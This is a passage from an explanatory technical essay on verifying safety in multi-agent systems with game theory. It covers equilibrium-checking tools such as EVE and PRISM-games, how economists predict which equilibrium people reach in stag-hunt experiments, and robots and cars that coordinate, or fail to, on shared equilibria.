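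In a parity game, each state has a number for each player, and a player wins if the smallest of their numbers that recurs forever is even. Programs can translate any temporal-logic goal into this form, but doing so can make the game enormously larger. Michael Ummels proved the result for parity goals in 2008. In an energy game, each player has a store that rises and falls, and wants it never to run out. The undecidability result comes from Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard's 2023 work on rational verification.

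The row about the cost of reaching a target comes from Bruyère and Raskin (2024), *As Soon as Possible but Rationally*. Their universal check is on leader-fixed equilibria and remains coNP-complete even if the designer has left parts of the system's program open. Constructing a program that passes is much harder, and Bruyère and Raskin leave open whether any algorithm can do it when the system faces at least two people. The row's existential entry applies when the designer may also choose the system's strategy.

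### When chance affects the game

*Rational Verification for Probabilistic Systems* illustrates both checks with a sender and a receiver who want to transmit data over a noisy network. At each step, each chooses to communicate or stay idle, and a block gets through only if both communicate. In one equilibrium, both always communicate and the data arrives with probability one. Another equilibrium is for both to always stay idle, because neither can achieve anything by communicating alone. The property "the data eventually arrives" therefore passes the existential check but fails the universal one.

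The paper also describes a network of servers that passes both checks. A server can resend a message until the receiving server reads it, and a server with a full inbox has to read a message. Each server can therefore achieve its goal without coordinating with the others.

In both examples a player either succeeds with probability one or fails. The problem becomes undecidable if players instead care about every increase in their probability of success. Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Verification with Quantitative Probabilistic Goals*, prove this for three players who take turns and use pure strategies. For any simple computer with two counters, they construct a game that has an equilibrium where a given property holds with probability one exactly when the computer never halts. No program can decide in general whether such a computer halts. The matching universal question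 is whether the property fails with positive probability in every equilibrium.

Even an endless search may not find an equilibrium with the required property when one exists. Hyland and colleagues prove that a program can always decide whether a given profile of finite-memory strategies is an equilibrium, so it could check all such profiles in turn. If this search always found an equilibrium with the property whenever one existed, it could also be used to confirm, for every computation that never halts, that it never halts. No program can do this, so some games have such equilibria only in strategies that need unlimited memory.

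Limiting players' memory is reasonable because people don't have unlimited memory, and it makes both checks PSPACE-complete. But the limit can change the result. Hyland and colleagues describe a two-player game with two equilibria in memoryless strategies, which depend only on the current state. Player 2 has no chance of success in either. With a little memory, the players have another equilibrium in which each succeeds with probability 1/3. An engineer who checked only memoryless strategies would wrongly conclude that player 2 can't succeed in equilibrium.

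Changing the model of what people want can also make the problem decidable. Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2025), in *Finding equilibria*, consider extreme pessimists, who judge a strategy by the worst payoff that has positive probability, and extreme optimists, who judge it by the best. If every player is one or the other, it is NP-complete to decide whether an equilibrium exists with each player's perceived payoff in a given range. If all are optimists, it takes polynomial time. The result depends only on which events are possible, not on their exact probabilities. It helps an engineer only if the people in the system have such attitudes, which might be true of a hacker who loses nothing by trying again but is unlikely for most drivers.

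### Searching for approximate equilibria

In *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games*, Asadi, Brice and Thejaswini (2025) make the problem easier with an algorithm that accepts approximate equilibria. The games include chance moves, and players take turns and receive a payoff between 0 and 1 when the game ends. Strategies are stationary, so they may randomise but depend only on the current position. The user specifies a range for each player's expected payoff.

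An engineer can use this to search for dangerous equilibria by adding an observer to the game. The observer makes no decisions and gets a payoff of 1 if the game ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is the probability of a crash.

Deciding whether an exact stationary equilibrium meets the payoff ranges is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. If players can use memory, the problem is undecidable. The algorithm of Asadi and colleagues promises less:

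- If an exact stationary equilibrium meets the ranges, the algorithm finds a stationary ε-equilibrium that meets them to within ε.
- If no stationary ε-equilibrium meets the ranges to within ε, the algorithm reports that it has found none.
- In all other cases, either answer is allowed.

Suppose the engineer searches for an equilibrium with a crash probability of at least 0.01 and sets ε to 0.001. If the algorithm finds a profile, that profile has a crash probability of at least 0.009, and no player could gain more than 0.001 by changing only their own strategy. There may be no exact equilibrium with a crash probability that high. If the algorithm finds nothing, every exact stationary equilibrium has a crash probability below 0.01. But some ε-equilibria may still be unsafe, because the third case allows the algorithm to miss them. An engineer who wants to allow for errors in people's choices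 needs a stronger guarantee.

The algorithm guesses everyone's probabilities and then checks whether any player could gain more than ε by switching strategies. An exact equilibrium may need extremely small probabilities. Asadi and colleagues give a five-player example in which the number of zeros after the decimal point grows exponentially with the size of the game. They therefore write probabilities in floating-point form, which stores the leading digits and the exponent separately, as in 3 × 10⁻⁵⁰. This keeps the guess short and is accurate enough for an approximate equilibrium.

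A real computer can't always guess correctly, so it may have to search a vast number of possibilities. Even the relaxed problem is NP-hard. To support a safety claim, the computer has to show that no dangerous equilibrium exists, which means ruling out every guess.

### A bound from correlated equilibria

For a one-round game with an explicit payoff table, an engineer can avoid the search by finding the worst correlated equilibrium with a linear programme, as in the passing game. Let p(s) be the probability of the joint action s, and let p(a, s₋ᵢ) be the probability that player i is told to take action a while the others are told to take s₋ᵢ. The distribution p is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every pair of actions a and b,

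Σ p(a, s₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(b, s₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum is over all the joint actions of the other players. The payoffs are fixed numbers, so each condition is linear in the unknown probabilities. The probability of an accident is also linear, since it is the sum of p(s) over the unsafe joint actions. A computer can therefore find its maximum in polynomial time. With two players and 100 actions each, the programme has 10,000 unknowns and 19,800 of these conditions, which is well within the reach of ordinary software.

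The conditions for a Nash equilibrium are harder to check because the players choose independently, which makes the probability of a joint action a product of unknowns and the problem nonlinear. But every Nash equilibrium also satisfies the linear conditions for a correlated equilibrium, so none can have a higher accident probability than the worst correlated equilibrium. If that probability is acceptable, the system passes the universal check.

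The solution of the linear programme also includes a short proof of the bound, in the form of a weight for each condition. For example, take the alarm game with the manager's guarantee of 4 to Ana if she checks alone. Write C for checking and T for trusting, with Ana's action first. The condition that Ana can't gain by checking when told to trust is −p(T, C) − p(T, T) ≥ 0. The same condition for Ben is −p(C, T) + 3p(T, T) ≥ 0. Adding four times Ana's condition to Ben's gives

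−4p(T, C) − p(C, T) − p(T, T) ≥ 0.

Probabilities can't be negative, so all three are zero and the operators always catch the fault. Anyone can check this proof without searching for equilibria.

A system can pass the universal check despite a high bound, as the passing game does with a bound of 0.4. In the original alarm game, the bound of 1 is exact because both operators trusting the controller is a Nash equilibrium.

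The method is practical only if the table is small enough to write down. With 50 players and two actions each, the table has about 10¹⁵ joint actions. Repeating a game makes the table grow even faster. If two players each choose between two actions for ten rounds and see all previous moves, a strategy must specify a choice after each of 349,525 histories, so each player has 2³⁴⁹⁵²⁵ pure strategies.

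In *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*, Parker (2023) reports that an extension of the PRISM-games tool computes correlated equilibria with less computation than Nash equilibria. The extension uses correlated equilibria to improve the players' joint results, whereas a safety check has to look for the worst equilibrium.

### EVE

The Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE) can check whether a property holds in some pure-strategy equilibrium and whether it holds in every one. The user describes each player's possible actions in a simple programming language and gives each player a temporal-logic goal. Gutierrez and colleagues built EVE on the algorithm described above.

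They timed EVE on the two queries described earlier about servers that gossip with each other.

| Servers | States | Existential query | Universal query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.24 s | 0.08 s |
| 3 | 8 | 0.43 s | 0.26 s |
| 4 | 16 | 3.5 s | 1.4 s |
| 5 | 32 | 36 s | 26 s |
| 6 | 64 | 634 s | 336 s |
| 7 | 128 | Over 2 hours | Over 2 hours |

The computer was a desktop with 8 GB of memory. A faster one would handle larger systems, but at the largest sizes in the table, each extra server multiplies the time by more than ten. Two older tools were slower. For the universal query with four servers, PRALINE took 549 seconds and MCMAS took 3,273. EVE performed better on a voting protocol for access to shared data, where the universal query took about 12 minutes with eight players. EVE spends most of its time translating the goals and the system description into parity games, and solving those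 games is comparatively fast.

Another benchmark is closer to AI safety. Two robots start in opposite corners of a grid with randomly placed obstacles, and each robot's goal is to reach a particular corner. The specification is that they never occupy the same square. On a 7 × 7 grid, checking whether this holds in some equilibrium (the existential query) took 49 seconds on average. A "yes" would not rule out a collision in another equilibrium. EVE could settle that by searching for an equilibrium with a collision, but Gutierrez and colleagues report times only for the existential query and for checking whether any equilibrium exists.

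The result also depends on what information a tool's strategies can use. In one three-player test game, EVE found an equilibrium but PRALINE and MCMAS found none. EVE's strategies can depend on the other players' past actions, while strategies in the other two tools can depend only on the states the game has passed through. If a tool finds no equilibrium, any claim about every equilibrium passes trivially. An engineer should therefore check that an equilibrium exists, and that the people in the real system can observe the information the tool's strategies use.

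EVE can't represent the alarm game's payoffs of 4, 3 and 0 directly, because its players either reach their goals or don't. If each operator's goal is for the fault to be caught, the pure equilibria are the same as in the original game. EVE's existential answer would then be "yes" and its universal answer "no". The counterexample would be the equilibrium in which both operators trust the controller. In this simplified version, however, an operator is no longer worse off for checking alone.

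### PRISM-games

PRISM-games handles chance and mixed strategies, but it reports on one selected equilibrium. *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2018) extended it to find an equilibrium with the highest total payoff for two players or two teams. The program works backwards from the end of the game. At each state it solves a one-round game whose payoffs include the values already calculated for later states, and it keeps the equilibrium with the highest total.

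In the alarm game, the payoffs total 8 when both operators check and 6 in the other two equilibria. PRISM-games would therefore report 8 and a strategy profile that catches every fault. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a similar example, in which one player and a team of two can hunt a stag together or act alone. That game has three equilibria, two with payoffs of 2 and 4 and one with payoffs of 6 and 9, and PRISM-games selects the one with 6 and 9.

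An equilibrium with a high total payoff can be unsafe. In the earlier variant of the alarm game where each operator gets 5 if both trust the controller, PRISM-games would select the unsafe equilibrium, with a total of 10. The existential answer is still "yes" in that variant, because it is also an equilibrium for both operators to check. The tool's result therefore doesn't settle either the existential or the universal question about safety, unless the players' payoffs already measure safety.

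In one case study, two robots cross a grid from opposite corners. A robot sometimes moves in a slightly different direction from the one it chose, and if both enter the same square, they crash and can't move again. Each robot maximises its own probability of reaching the opposite corner. With no time limit and a grid of at least 4 × 4, each robot reaches its goal with probability one in the equilibrium that PRISM-games selects. This proves that the robots can cross safely while pursuing their own goals, but not that two robots from different manufacturers, each programmed with its part of some equilibrium, would do so.

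The robots' probabilities of success are lower with a time limit. For a 4 × 4 grid and four steps, the two probabilities add up to 1.55 in the selected equilibrium. Their probabilities of failure then add up to 0.45, so in that equilibrium, though not necessarily in others, the probability that a crash stops either robot is at most 45 percent.

An equilibrium can also have a higher total than the one PRISM-games reports. Suppose two people play a prisoners' dilemma and then the alarm game. In the dilemma, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other gets 0. They plan to cooperate and then both check, but if either defects, both will trust the controller instead of checking. Each gets 3 + 4 = 7 by following the plan and 4 + 3 = 7 by defecting in the dilemma, so the plan is an equilibrium with a total of 14. PRISM-games would select both checking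 in the second round whatever happened in the first. Both players would then defect in the dilemma, and the tool would report a total of 10.

The program finds all the equilibria of each one-round game before it discards all but one. A small change would let it report the worst equilibrium of a single-round game. In a longer game, taking the worst equilibrium at every state could still miss a worse one that depends on rewards or threats in later rounds.

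Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, added an option to the tool for finding "social cost" equilibria. Although these have the lowest total, the option doesn't search for the worst equilibrium, because it treats payoffs as costs that the players want to reduce. In the alarm game, it would select a profile with a total of 3, in which one operator checks and the other trusts the controller, and this profile isn't an equilibrium of the game.

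Speed depends mainly on how many choices the players have. The largest models that Kwiatkowska and colleagues analysed within two hours had over 2 million states, but the limit was tens of thousands of states when players had choices in almost every one. For games without a time limit, the program repeats its calculation until the total stops changing noticeably, but this doesn't guarantee an accurate result.

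### Uncertain probabilities

A model's probabilities are usually estimates. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends PRISM-games so that the user can give a range for each probability and the program assumes the worst case. A robust equilibrium is a profile that remains an equilibrium for every combination of probabilities within the ranges. The program finds the lowest total payoff each robust equilibrium can give within the ranges, and selects the equilibrium for which this payoff is highest.

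For the robots, He and Parker allowed each probability to vary by 0.01 in either direction. The time limit, in steps, equals the width of the grid.

| Grid | Total with exact probabilities | Worst-case total | Time with exact probabilities | Time with ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 1.55 | 1.50 | 0.26 s | 0.60 s |
| 8 × 8 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.0 s | 55 s |
| 12 × 12 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 8.6 s | 2,896 s |

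The worst-case figure allows for errors in the probabilities, but it still describes the most favourable robust equilibrium. A reader of a safety report could easily misread "robust" as meaning that the figure covers whichever equilibrium people reach.

The alarm game has no chance moves, so the probability ranges don't affect it. Suppose, though, that two operators who both check catch the fault with a probability between 0.9 and 0.98, and that each gets 4 if they catch it and 0 if they miss it. Checking together is then worth between 3.6 and 3.92 to each, which is always more than the 3 from trusting the controller. Both checking is therefore a robust equilibrium. The program would report its worst-case total of 7.2, but not that both trusting the controller is also a robust equilibrium.

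If the range is 0.7 to 0.98, checking together may yield only 2.8, so it is no longer a robust equilibrium. The only robust equilibrium is for both to trust the controller, and the program would select that profile, with a total of 6 and no faults caught. The engineer would learn from this that the safe equilibrium depends on how reliable the checks are. But a game may have no robust equilibrium, even if it has an equilibrium for every possible set of probabilities. In that case the program stops without returning a value, which is not evidence of safety.

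## Which equilibrium people reach

PRISM-games reports the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. If people reliably reached that equilibrium, an engineer would only have to check whether it is safe. Economists have proposed several rules for predicting which equilibrium people will reach and have tested them in laboratories on games much like the alarm game.

### Focal points

Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that when two people can't communicate, they coordinate on whatever stands out to both of them, which he called a focal point. What stands out depends on names, habits and shared experience, none of which appear in a table of payoffs.

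Checking might be the focal point of the alarm game, because an alarm usually means that somebody should go and look. After a year of false alarms, trusting the controller might become the focal point instead. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so an engineer would have to study the crew to find out which one is focal for them.

*Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1991) describes an experiment that illustrates how arbitrary a focal point can be. Groups of nine people repeatedly chose numbers from 1 to 7, and each person earned more by being closer to the group's median. Everyone choosing the same number was an equilibrium, whichever number it was. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that almost every group settled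 on a single number within five or ten rounds. That number depended on the first-round median, which varied considerably between treatments. An observer could have predicted it from the first round, but not from the payoffs alone.

Crawford also explains why some meetings between drivers are harder to coordinate than others. Two drivers who meet head-on have to do the same thing, such as keep left, so a population can settle on a convention. At a crossroads, one driver must go and the other must stop. If nothing distinguishes their roles, the only stable pattern in a large population is for half the drivers to go and half to stop, so in half of all meetings both drivers go or both stop. A traffic light solves the problem by giving each driver a different signal.

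### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two rules for predicting which equilibrium people reach, using only the payoffs. One rule picks the payoff-dominant equilibrium, in which every player gets more than in any other. In the alarm game, each operator gets 4 if both check and 3 in the other equilibria, so this rule predicts that both will check.

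Risk dominance compares how much each operator would lose by being the only one to deviate from each equilibrium. The loss is 4 − 3 = 1 when both check and 3 − 0 = 3 when both trust the controller. The rule multiplies the two operators' losses at each equilibrium and selects the equilibrium with the larger product. The products are 1 × 1 = 1 and 3 × 3 = 9, so it predicts that both will trust the controller.

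In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant action is also the best choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to take either action. At even odds, checking is worth 2 to Ana and trusting the controller is worth 3.

In 1988, Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance when it conflicted with risk dominance, so an engineer who followed them would have approved the alarm system. But Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, quotes a 1995 article in which Harsanyi changed his mind and used only risk dominance, which would have led the engineer to reject it.

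Neither rule predicts which side drivers will take in the passing game, because the drivers get the same payoffs whether they all keep left or all keep right, and a driver who switches sides alone loses the same amount in either case.

### Why small errors favour the less risky equilibrium

Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, studied global games, in which chance determines the payoffs and each player observes them with a small error. They proved that in games with two players and two actions, repeatedly removing dominated strategies leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink to zero.

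To apply this to the alarm game, let x be the payoff from trusting the controller, and suppose it varies from one fault to the next. Each operator observes x with a small error. An operator who is sure that x is above 4 will trust the controller, because the payoff from checking is at most 4.

Suppose Ana's reading is slightly below 4. Ben's reading is about as likely to be higher than hers as lower, so there is almost an even chance that it is above 4, where he is sure to trust the controller. Checking is then worth little more than 2 to Ana, so she trusts the controller too. An operator with a slightly lower reading will take this into account and trust it as well. The same reasoning applies to lower and lower readings until x is about 2, where even odds make the two actions equally good.

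A similar argument starts from readings below 0, where checking is best whatever the other operator does, and works upwards to 2. So if the errors are very small, operators check when x is below 2 and trust the controller when x is above 2. In the alarm game x is 3, so both trust the controller. If both knew for certain that x was 3, checking together would still be an equilibrium.

Real operators probably would not reason this far. If every reading is within 0.01 of the truth, two readings differ by at most 0.02, so each step of the argument can lower the threshold by at most 0.02. Lowering it from 4 to 3 takes at least 50 steps, far more than the three or four that people usually manage in experiments.

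*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) reached the same prediction without assuming sophisticated reasoning. In its model, members of a population move towards whichever action is currently doing better, but occasionally switch at random. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the population still spends a substantial share of its time there when random switches are extremely rare. In symmetric games with two actions and two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the stable one. Peyton Young published a related theory in the same year.

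Suppose 100 operators work in changing pairs. If all of them check, about 25 have to stop checking by mistake in the same round before trusting the controller becomes the better choice. If all of them trust it, about 75 have to start checking by mistake in the same round before checking becomes the better choice. Twenty-five simultaneous mistakes are far more likely than 75, so in the very long run the operators nearly always trust the controller.

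But the very long run may never arrive. If each operator makes a mistake in 1 percent of rounds and corrects it by the next, the chance that 25 of them err together is about one in 10²⁷ per round, so operators who start by checking would keep checking for longer than any plant will exist. For a crew of two, the theory doesn't favour either equilibrium, because one mistake by Ben can lead Ana to trust the controller too, and one mistake can also lead them both back to checking.

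### What people did in games like the alarm game

Economists call a game like the alarm game a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combined data from eight laboratory experiments with 970 participants, who changed partners between rounds and could not communicate.

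One of these experiments, *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, used payoffs of 70, 55 and 10, which are the alarm game's payoffs of 4, 3 and 0 multiplied by 15 and increased by 10. In this experiment and several of the others, the cautious action paid the same whatever the partner did. The table converts the payoffs of all such games to the alarm game's scale, so that they differ only in what a person gets for checking alone.

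| Payoff for checking alone | Confidence needed to check | Participants | Checked in round 1 | Checked in round 8 | Range across sessions in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 33% | 10 | 90% | 100% | One session |
| 2 | 50% | 90 | 69% | 90% | 70–100% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 90 | 73% | 53% | 36–69% |
| 0 (alarm game) | 75% | 110 | 60% | 56% | 0–100% |
| −1 | 80% | 80 | 41% | 13% | 0–50% |

Checking is worthwhile only if a person is confident enough that the other will check, and the second column shows how much confidence is needed. People check less often when they need more confidence, but neither selection rule predicts what they do. Payoff dominance predicts that everyone will check in all five games, and risk dominance predicts that nobody will check in the last three.

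In the game that had the same payoffs as the alarm game, some sessions ended with everybody checking and others with nobody checking. Crawford's account of learning helps to explain this. When people meet in random pairs, checking has a higher payoff than not checking if more than 75 percent of the others check, and a lower one if fewer do. Small differences in how sessions begin can therefore move them towards opposite equilibria.

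The averages also don't show how often pairs reached no equilibrium. If 56 percent of people check and they meet at random, both check in 31 percent of pairs, neither checks in 19 percent, and exactly one checks in the other 49 percent. The proportion of mismatched pairs would be lower here because some sessions had already settled on one action. Showing that a safety property holds in every equilibrium doesn't cover the mismatched pairs, because they aren't in equilibrium.

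Dal Bó and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which 70 students played 16 stag hunts at once in each of 15 rounds. The efficient action, which corresponds to checking, was risk-dominant in half of the games. By the last round, most students chose it in seven of the 16 games. In one game where it was risk-dominant, more than 90 percent of the students in one session came to choose it, but fewer than 20 percent in another session did.

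The students' choices also depended on how many games they played. In a game that required 62 percent confidence, only 20 percent of the students chose the efficient action in the last round when they played it alongside 15 other games. The rate was high in a different group that played only that game. An operator watching one alarm may therefore behave differently from one watching 16.

These results suggest that a designer can influence which equilibrium people reach even without removing the bad one. If the manager guarantees 2.5 to any operator who checks alone, the game matches the first row of the table, where all ten participants ended up checking. But the system would still fail the universal check. The manager can avoid relying on a prediction about which equilibrium operators will reach by raising the guarantee slightly above 3, as described earlier.

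### Large groups and lasting pairs

Coordination becomes much harder when safety depends on everyone in a large group. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) had groups of 14 to 16 students choose effort levels from 1 to 7. According to Crawford, each student received $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $0.10 times their own effort. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

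Any outcome in which all the students choose the same level of effort is an equilibrium, and they all prefer the one at 7. Their first choices varied widely, but by the tenth round 72 percent were choosing the lowest level. The experimenters then removed the cost of effort, which made 7 at least as good as any other choice no matter what the others did. By the fifth round, 96 percent were choosing 7. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84 percent were choosing the lowest level within five rounds.

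The collapse is understandable because choosing 7 is riskier in a larger group. If a student expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is as good as choosing 1 only if there is at least a 50 percent chance that all the others choose 7. With one partner, that is just the chance that the partner chooses 7. With 15 others who choose independently, each has to choose 7 with a probability of at least about 95.5 percent.

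The experimenters also had some of the same students play in pairs. When partners stayed together, 90 percent of the students reached the highest level within seven rounds, even though they had just seen a large group collapse. When partners changed every round, there was no clear trend.

Ana and Ben resemble a fixed pair if they work every shift together. But they need 75 percent confidence to check, while the paired students needed only 50 percent to prefer choosing 7 over choosing 1. A plant where 16 people must all respond to an alarm is closer to the large groups, and its engineer should not expect them to reach the best equilibrium just because they all prefer it.

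### When people can send messages

A simple way to help people coordinate is to let them announce what they will do. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, tested this with a game equivalent to the last row of the table. The cautious action paid 800 whatever the partner did, and the efficient one paid 1,000 if both chose it and 0 otherwise. Charness reports how often pairs reached the efficient equilibrium in the last 11 of 22 rounds:

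| Messages before the game | Efficient equilibrium |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| From one player | 53% |
| From both players | 90% |

Cooper and colleagues summarise the last result by saying that two-way communication always leads to the efficient equilibrium. The difference between 90 percent and always matters for a safety claim, because at 90 percent one pair in ten would miss the fault.

Charness ran an experiment in Barcelona in which one player sent written messages. Over ten rounds with changing partners, pairs reached the efficient equilibrium in 86 percent of 330 encounters and reached neither pure equilibrium in 11 percent. Without messages, pairs reached the efficient equilibrium in only 13 to 21 percent of encounters, depending on the payoffs. In 23 to 44 percent of them, one player chose the efficient action while the other chose the cautious one.

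Robert Aumann had argued that messages should make no difference in such games. In Charness's version, a player who chooses the cautious action earns more if the partner takes the risk, so the sender has a reason to promise the efficient action even when planning not to take it. Charness found that messages did make a difference when senders wrote them before choosing an action, but when senders had to choose first, the results were not dramatically different from those without messages.

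Aumann's argument does not apply to Ana and Ben. An operator who trusts the controller gets 3 whatever the other operator does and so gains nothing by lying, which should make messages between them more credible. Their messages would be much less credible if checking were against the operators' interests. In Charness's prisoners' dilemma, 79 percent of senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of those who promised did.

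Messages can have smaller effects than in these experiments. Charness describes a study by Clark and colleagues in which both players sent messages in a game of the kind Aumann had in mind. Players announced the efficient action 81 percent of the time but chose it only 42 percent of the time. Without messages, they chose it 19 percent of the time.

Letting operators see each other's actions could work better than messages. Suppose a control room panel shows Ben that Ana has already started checking, so he does better by checking too. If Ana knows he will see the panel and respond this way, she checks. Both checking is the only subgame-perfect outcome, so the engineer no longer has to predict how two people will guess each other's intentions.

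### When robots follow different equilibria

Vehicles that fail to coordinate may crash, whereas laboratory participants lose only a little money. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) studies this risk with simulated cars. Its program searches for equilibria between several vehicles and selects the one that scores best on a measure the user chooses. At a crossroads, for example, car A goes first if the measure gives it at least as much weight as car B, and otherwise car B goes first.

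Every joint plan that the program returns is free of collisions, so the cars are safe if they all follow the same one. Engle and colleagues tested what happens when each car follows its part of a plan from a different equilibrium. The cars collided in most cases when they did not adjust their plans along the way.

Engle and colleagues ran a second version to test whether cars would avoid this if they kept observing each other. Each car updated its plan at every step after seeing where the others had moved. Each time, it chose the equilibrium that was best for itself and assumed that the others would follow it too. The cars still collided in almost all scenarios, including when three cars merged on a motorway and when one car overtook another by using the oncoming lane. The rare successes came in simple encounters, such as two cars that started far apart on a racetrack.

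This is the passing game with realistic steering and acceleration. "No collision" holds in every equilibrium the program would select, but it fails when the cars select different equilibria.

The experiment doesn't provide a crash rate for real roads. Engle and colleagues don't report the number of runs or collisions, and each car kept planning as if the others would give way, even after they hadn't. The cars also planned in one-second steps, while a human driver can brake in the middle of a manoeuvre.

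Engle and colleagues suggest that mismatched equilibria may explain some human accidents. They cite reports that misjudging another driver's path or speed contributes to at least 13 percent of accidents in the United States and 11 percent of fatal ones in Britain. But a driver can also misjudge a car's speed because of darkness or distraction, so these figures don't measure how many drivers were following different equilibria.

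If all the cars use the same measure to select an equilibrium, and only one equilibrium scores best, the mismatch disappears. A regulator could require this of self-driving cars with the same information. This requirement would not help with human drivers, who can't run the program.

### Inferring which equilibrium people are following

A robot among people could instead watch what they do and adapt to the equilibrium they seem to be following. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, tested this in simulations of a robot and two people crossing an open space. Each tries to reach a goal with little effort, at low speed and without colliding.

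Even this small problem has eight kinds of equilibrium. In two of them, all three curve around each other, either clockwise or anticlockwise. In the other six, they cross the middle one after another, and there is one equilibrium for each possible order. (These are local equilibria, in which nobody gains by changing their strategy slightly, though a large change might still help.)

The robot identifies the equilibrium in four steps:

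1. It starts from 50 randomly chosen sets of strategies and calculates the equilibrium that each one leads to.
2. It predicts from each equilibrium where everyone will move next.
3. It observes where they actually move, and gives more weight to the equilibria that predicted this well.
4. It follows its own part of the equilibrium with the most weight, and repeats the process every tenth of a second.

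Peters and colleagues compared this robot with one that picked an equilibrium at random. In 100 simulations where the robot only observed three other players, inferring the equilibrium substantially reduced the error in predicting their positions. The improvement came in the middle of the ten-second forecast, when the players had to settle who would pass first. Both methods were accurate at the beginning and end because the robot knew everyone's current position and goal.

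In another 100 simulations, the robot took part in the encounter. Inference reduced the costs of all three players, including the two simulated people. It also reduced costs with five players, where the robot gained even more. However, each planning step with five players took an average of 3.2 seconds, so this version could not yet keep up with real movement.

The method assumes that the people have already agreed on an equilibrium. Peters and colleagues justify this by suggesting that humans can communicate through subtle cues that are hard for robots to detect. The assumption is harmless with one person, but with two or more it rules out the kind of miscoordination that makes Dora and Emil crash. If a robot had met those two drivers in the lane, no equilibrium would have explained what both were doing.

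The simulated people also made the task easier, because Peters and colleagues generated their behaviour by solving the same game that the robot used to predict them. There was therefore always some equilibrium for the robot to find. Real people might have different goals or follow an equilibrium that none of the 50 starting points leads to. The results are averages of a cost that combines travel, effort and closeness to others, so a lower average doesn't show that collisions became rarer, let alone that they never happen.

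### A test with real people

Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, tried a similar idea with simulated and real people. A robot arm and a person's arm, both simulated on a screen, had to move separate objects across a shared table. In some equilibria the robot went first, and in others the person did. The robot combined what it had inferred about the other player's preferences with a social norm that whoever is closer to their goal goes first.

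They compared it with a selfish robot, which always chose the equilibrium that was best for itself, and a defensive one, which prepared for the worst. They measured safety by counting how often the simulator had to stop the arms to prevent a collision.

Over 30 trials with simulated people, the inferring robot finished about as quickly as the selfish robot and needed far fewer safety stops. The defensive robot needed the fewest stops but was the slowest.

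With six real participants, the inferring robot needed the most safety stops of the three. The selfish robot needed about as few as the defensive one, although Bansal and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Over successive trials, the number of stops fell with the selfish and defensive robots, but rose and then levelled off with the inferring robot.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to avoid the robots that behaved consistently. Someone who discovers that a robot always goes first can wait. A robot that keeps adapting to the person is harder to learn, because each is trying to predict the other. They also note that the robot could act faster than the participants, which may have affected the results. With only six participants, they did not run significance tests, so the ranking could change in a larger study.

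The selfish robot's success with people fits the leader-fixed model, although people needed time to learn what the robot would do. A pedestrian who meets a delivery robot only once has no earlier trials to learn from, so the designer would have to make clear what the robot will do before their paths cross.
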